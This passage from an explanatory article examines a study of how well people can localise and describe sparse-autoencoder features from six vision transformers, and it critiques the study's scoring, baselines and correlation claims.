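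Those scores also came from different participants. When Colin's group repeated the task for nearly the same ResNet-50 units in 2024, people scored 78.8% instead of 83%. With that figure, the gain would be 18.8 points, or 47% of the possible gain. For a sound comparison, researchers would give the ordinary and control trials to people from the same pool, then correct the scores.

Neither formula is clearly right, because nobody knows how people combine recognition with elimination. Someone who can't make sense of the strongly activating images may study the others more carefully, and someone who recognises the feature at once may never look at them. The control experiment therefore shows that a raw difference of three points isn't enough to rank two networks, but not that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

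### Clicking where a feature fires

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. One tests localizability, which is whether a person can predict where a feature will be active in a new photograph. The other tests semanticity, which is whether a person can describe the feature accurately.

The features were directions from sparse autoencoders, one trained on the last layer of each of six vision transformers. The researchers avoided single units because comparing them can hide differences between networks if superposition affects some networks more than others. According to their 2026 paper, the group had found this uneven effect in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, a comparison of units and directions published in a journal that year.

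To test directions with similar roles in every model, they chose 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different broad category. For each photograph, they took the three directions that contributed most to the answer of a classifier that used the model's output. This gave 1,677 photograph-direction pairs per model. Since some directions were selected for several photographs, the number of different directions ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for one of the supervised models.

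A participant saw a synthetic image for the direction, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the direction was active. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. The participant then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be, and the researchers compared the click with the new photograph's heatmap.

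Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5. Suppose a feature is active only on a dog's nose, so that m, the share of pixels below average heat, is 0.8. A click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the others then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. If the activity is more spread out and m is 0.5, a click at the same percentile scores 0.90.

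The researchers call this score "chance-anchored", but random clicking scores 0.5 on average only if m is 0.5. When every point is equally likely to be clicked, the average is 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.35 for the feature on the dog's nose. Features confined to a small area therefore have a lower true baseline, so a score of 0.75 for one of them is further above chance than it appears.

People who have learned nothing from the reference images may still click on the main object in the photograph rather than at random. This strategy could score well, because the researchers selected directions that help to classify the photographs, and such directions will often be active on the main object. A similar strategy worked fairly well in the 2021 occlusion experiment. The paper reports no control for this in the clicking task. The researchers could run one by showing people the reference images for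 one direction and scoring their clicks against the heatmap for another.

The task also doesn't test whether people know when a feature is absent. Ruth, looking for a "dog face", and Karl, looking for "fur", would both click on a poodle's head. A photograph of a sheep would reveal the difference only if Ruth could answer that the feature wasn't there.

### Describing a feature

To measure semanticity, the researchers showed participants the same kind of material and asked them to describe the feature and rate their confidence. The researchers then scored the descriptions for plausibility (how well they fit the images) and agreement (how well different people's descriptions matched).

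To measure plausibility, they cropped each of the nine photographs to a 96-pixel square around the hottest point and used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between the description and each crop. Cropping helps to reward precise descriptions. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 on whole photographs, but on crops the longer description scored 0.290 and the shorter one 0.261. Differences of a few hundredths are not trivial, because CLIP's similarities between texts and images cover a narrow range. Scores in the study ran from about 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from other directions averaged 0.19.

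To measure agreement, the researchers used a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of descriptions for the same direction. They did this for about 300 directions per model, chosen to cover the whole range of localizability scores.

The paper gives a chance level for plausibility but not for agreement. Its agreement scores therefore have the same weakness as those for MILAN's human descriptions, since people who called half of a model's directions "animals" would often agree.

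### Six models

The final analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Of those people, 228 did the clicking task, according to *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short conference paper on that task by Colin, Oliver and Serre.

Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models about the same size as ViT-B, trained on broad data to serve many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The table gives the median for localizability, plausibility and agreement, and the average for confidence.

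| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than every foundation model on all three measures of understanding. Clicking and writing gave similar results, which is reassuring because a habit of clicking on the main object can't explain why people also wrote more similar descriptions for ViT-B.

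Colin and colleagues designed the study to compare models, not single directions. In a pilot, they had found that testing more features improved their estimate of a model's average more than testing each feature repeatedly, so each direction in the main experiment received only about one and a half clicks on average. Finding out which of DINOv3's directions are interpretable would require many more clicks per direction.

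People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but the model came last on both localizability and agreement. It would have ranked first if researchers had asked only about confidence. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). People can confidently disagree about a direction if its images suggest several clear themes.

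### Heatmaps, judges and dictionaries

Localizability depends on the heatmap correctly showing where a feature is active. To check this, the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from HSIC, another method that alters parts of an image and measures the effect. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP, and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place. The paper describes the broad order as preserved, which is fair for the top and bottom of the list. But the size of ViT-B's lead and DINOv2's ranking as the hardest model to localise evidently depend on the heatmap method.

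The plausibility scores passed a similar check more easily. CLIP was both the judge and one of the models under test, which might have given it an advantage, so the researchers scored the descriptions again with six other models that compare images with text. The main conclusion about plausibility held, since the two supervised models took the first two places every time. SigLIP always came last, even when it was the judge. The order of the other foundation models could change with the judge. CLIP was the best foundation model under the original judge, but second to last when BLIP was the judge.

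The directions depend on the sparse autoencoders as well as on the models. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, about 84% of DINOv2's directions had a reasonably close match in the second autoencoder, but only 50% of CLIP's did. Leaving out the directions without a match changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points, so unstable directions don't explain the results.

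The variation that the dictionaries failed to reproduce is a bigger concern. Those for ViT-S and ViT-B reproduced about 71% of the variation in the models' activations, while SigLIP's reproduced 90%. If the missing part is hard to interpret, the test favoured the supervised models by leaving out more of it. The researchers argue that reproduction quality can't explain the pattern, because ViT-S and ViT-B were almost equal on it but differed by 5.7 points in localizability. This shows that reproduction quality isn't the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the gap between supervised and foundation models.

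### Capable models and focal features

Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its performance. They found no significant correlation between any of their three measures of interpretability and how well the models classified ImageNet images, marked objects pixel by pixel, or grouped image regions into objects. But with six models, a correlation must be larger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a strong relation.

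The paper reports a Spearman correlation of −0.48 between localizability and ImageNet accuracy. Colin, Oliver and Serre list the accuracies and report the same −0.48 without calling it a rank correlation. Their figures give that value only with Pearson's formula, which uses the scores themselves, whereas Spearman's uses only the models' rank order. The Spearman correlation is about −0.75. Neither value is significant, but the more accurate models tended to score lower on localizability. The data are as compatible with a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as with no relation.

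The researchers found two properties associated with higher scores. One was a model's agreement with people about broad categories, measured by whether they chose the same odd one out from three pictures of objects. This agreement had a correlation of 0.84 with localizability, although the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.77, which is not significant for six models. Agreement about fine visual details did not predict interpretability.

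The stronger predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature is active in only a small part of an image. The researchers measured it with Hoyer's formula. For a heatmap x with n pixels,

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. In a heatmap of four pixels, the values 1, 1, 1, 1 give H = 0, because the activity is uniform, and 1, 0, 0, 0 give H = 1. The values 1, 1, 0, 0 give 0.59, whether the two active pixels are neighbours or in opposite corners. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

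This makes sense, since a feature confined to a dog's nose gives people something definite to point at and name. But the same method, RISE, produced both the heatmaps used to measure locality and those used to score the clicks. If RISE produced blurred heatmaps for a model, the model's locality would look low, participants would see less helpful reference material, and the target for their clicks would be less reliable. This problem would affect the correlation with agreement least, because agreement is scored only from the descriptions, although the people who wrote them had also seen the heatmaps.

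The 2023 study had looked for a similar relation among single units and did not find one. Both findings can be true, because one is about differences between units and the other is about differences between models' averages. For example, ViT-B might have more focal features than DINOv2 but be easier to understand because it learned from human labels. Locality would then predict which model is easier to understand, even if focal and diffuse features within each model were equally easy.

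Differences between the tasks could also explain why locality predicts localizability but not forced-choice scores. To click on a feature, people need to know where it is. To choose between two photographs, they need to know only which one contains the feature, so it may not matter whether it fills the image or occupies one corner. This explains less well why locality also predicts how people describe features.

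How researchers should train models depends on which explanation is right. Colin and colleagues suggest training for more local features. They point to DINOv3, whose training encourages such features and which scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. But if locality only happens to accompany whatever makes a model easier to understand, this training could produce smaller features that are just as obscure. Researchers could use the existing clicks as a first test. Each direction has too few clicks to be scored reliably on its own, but they could sort each model's directions into focal and diffuse groups and compare the two groups' average scores.
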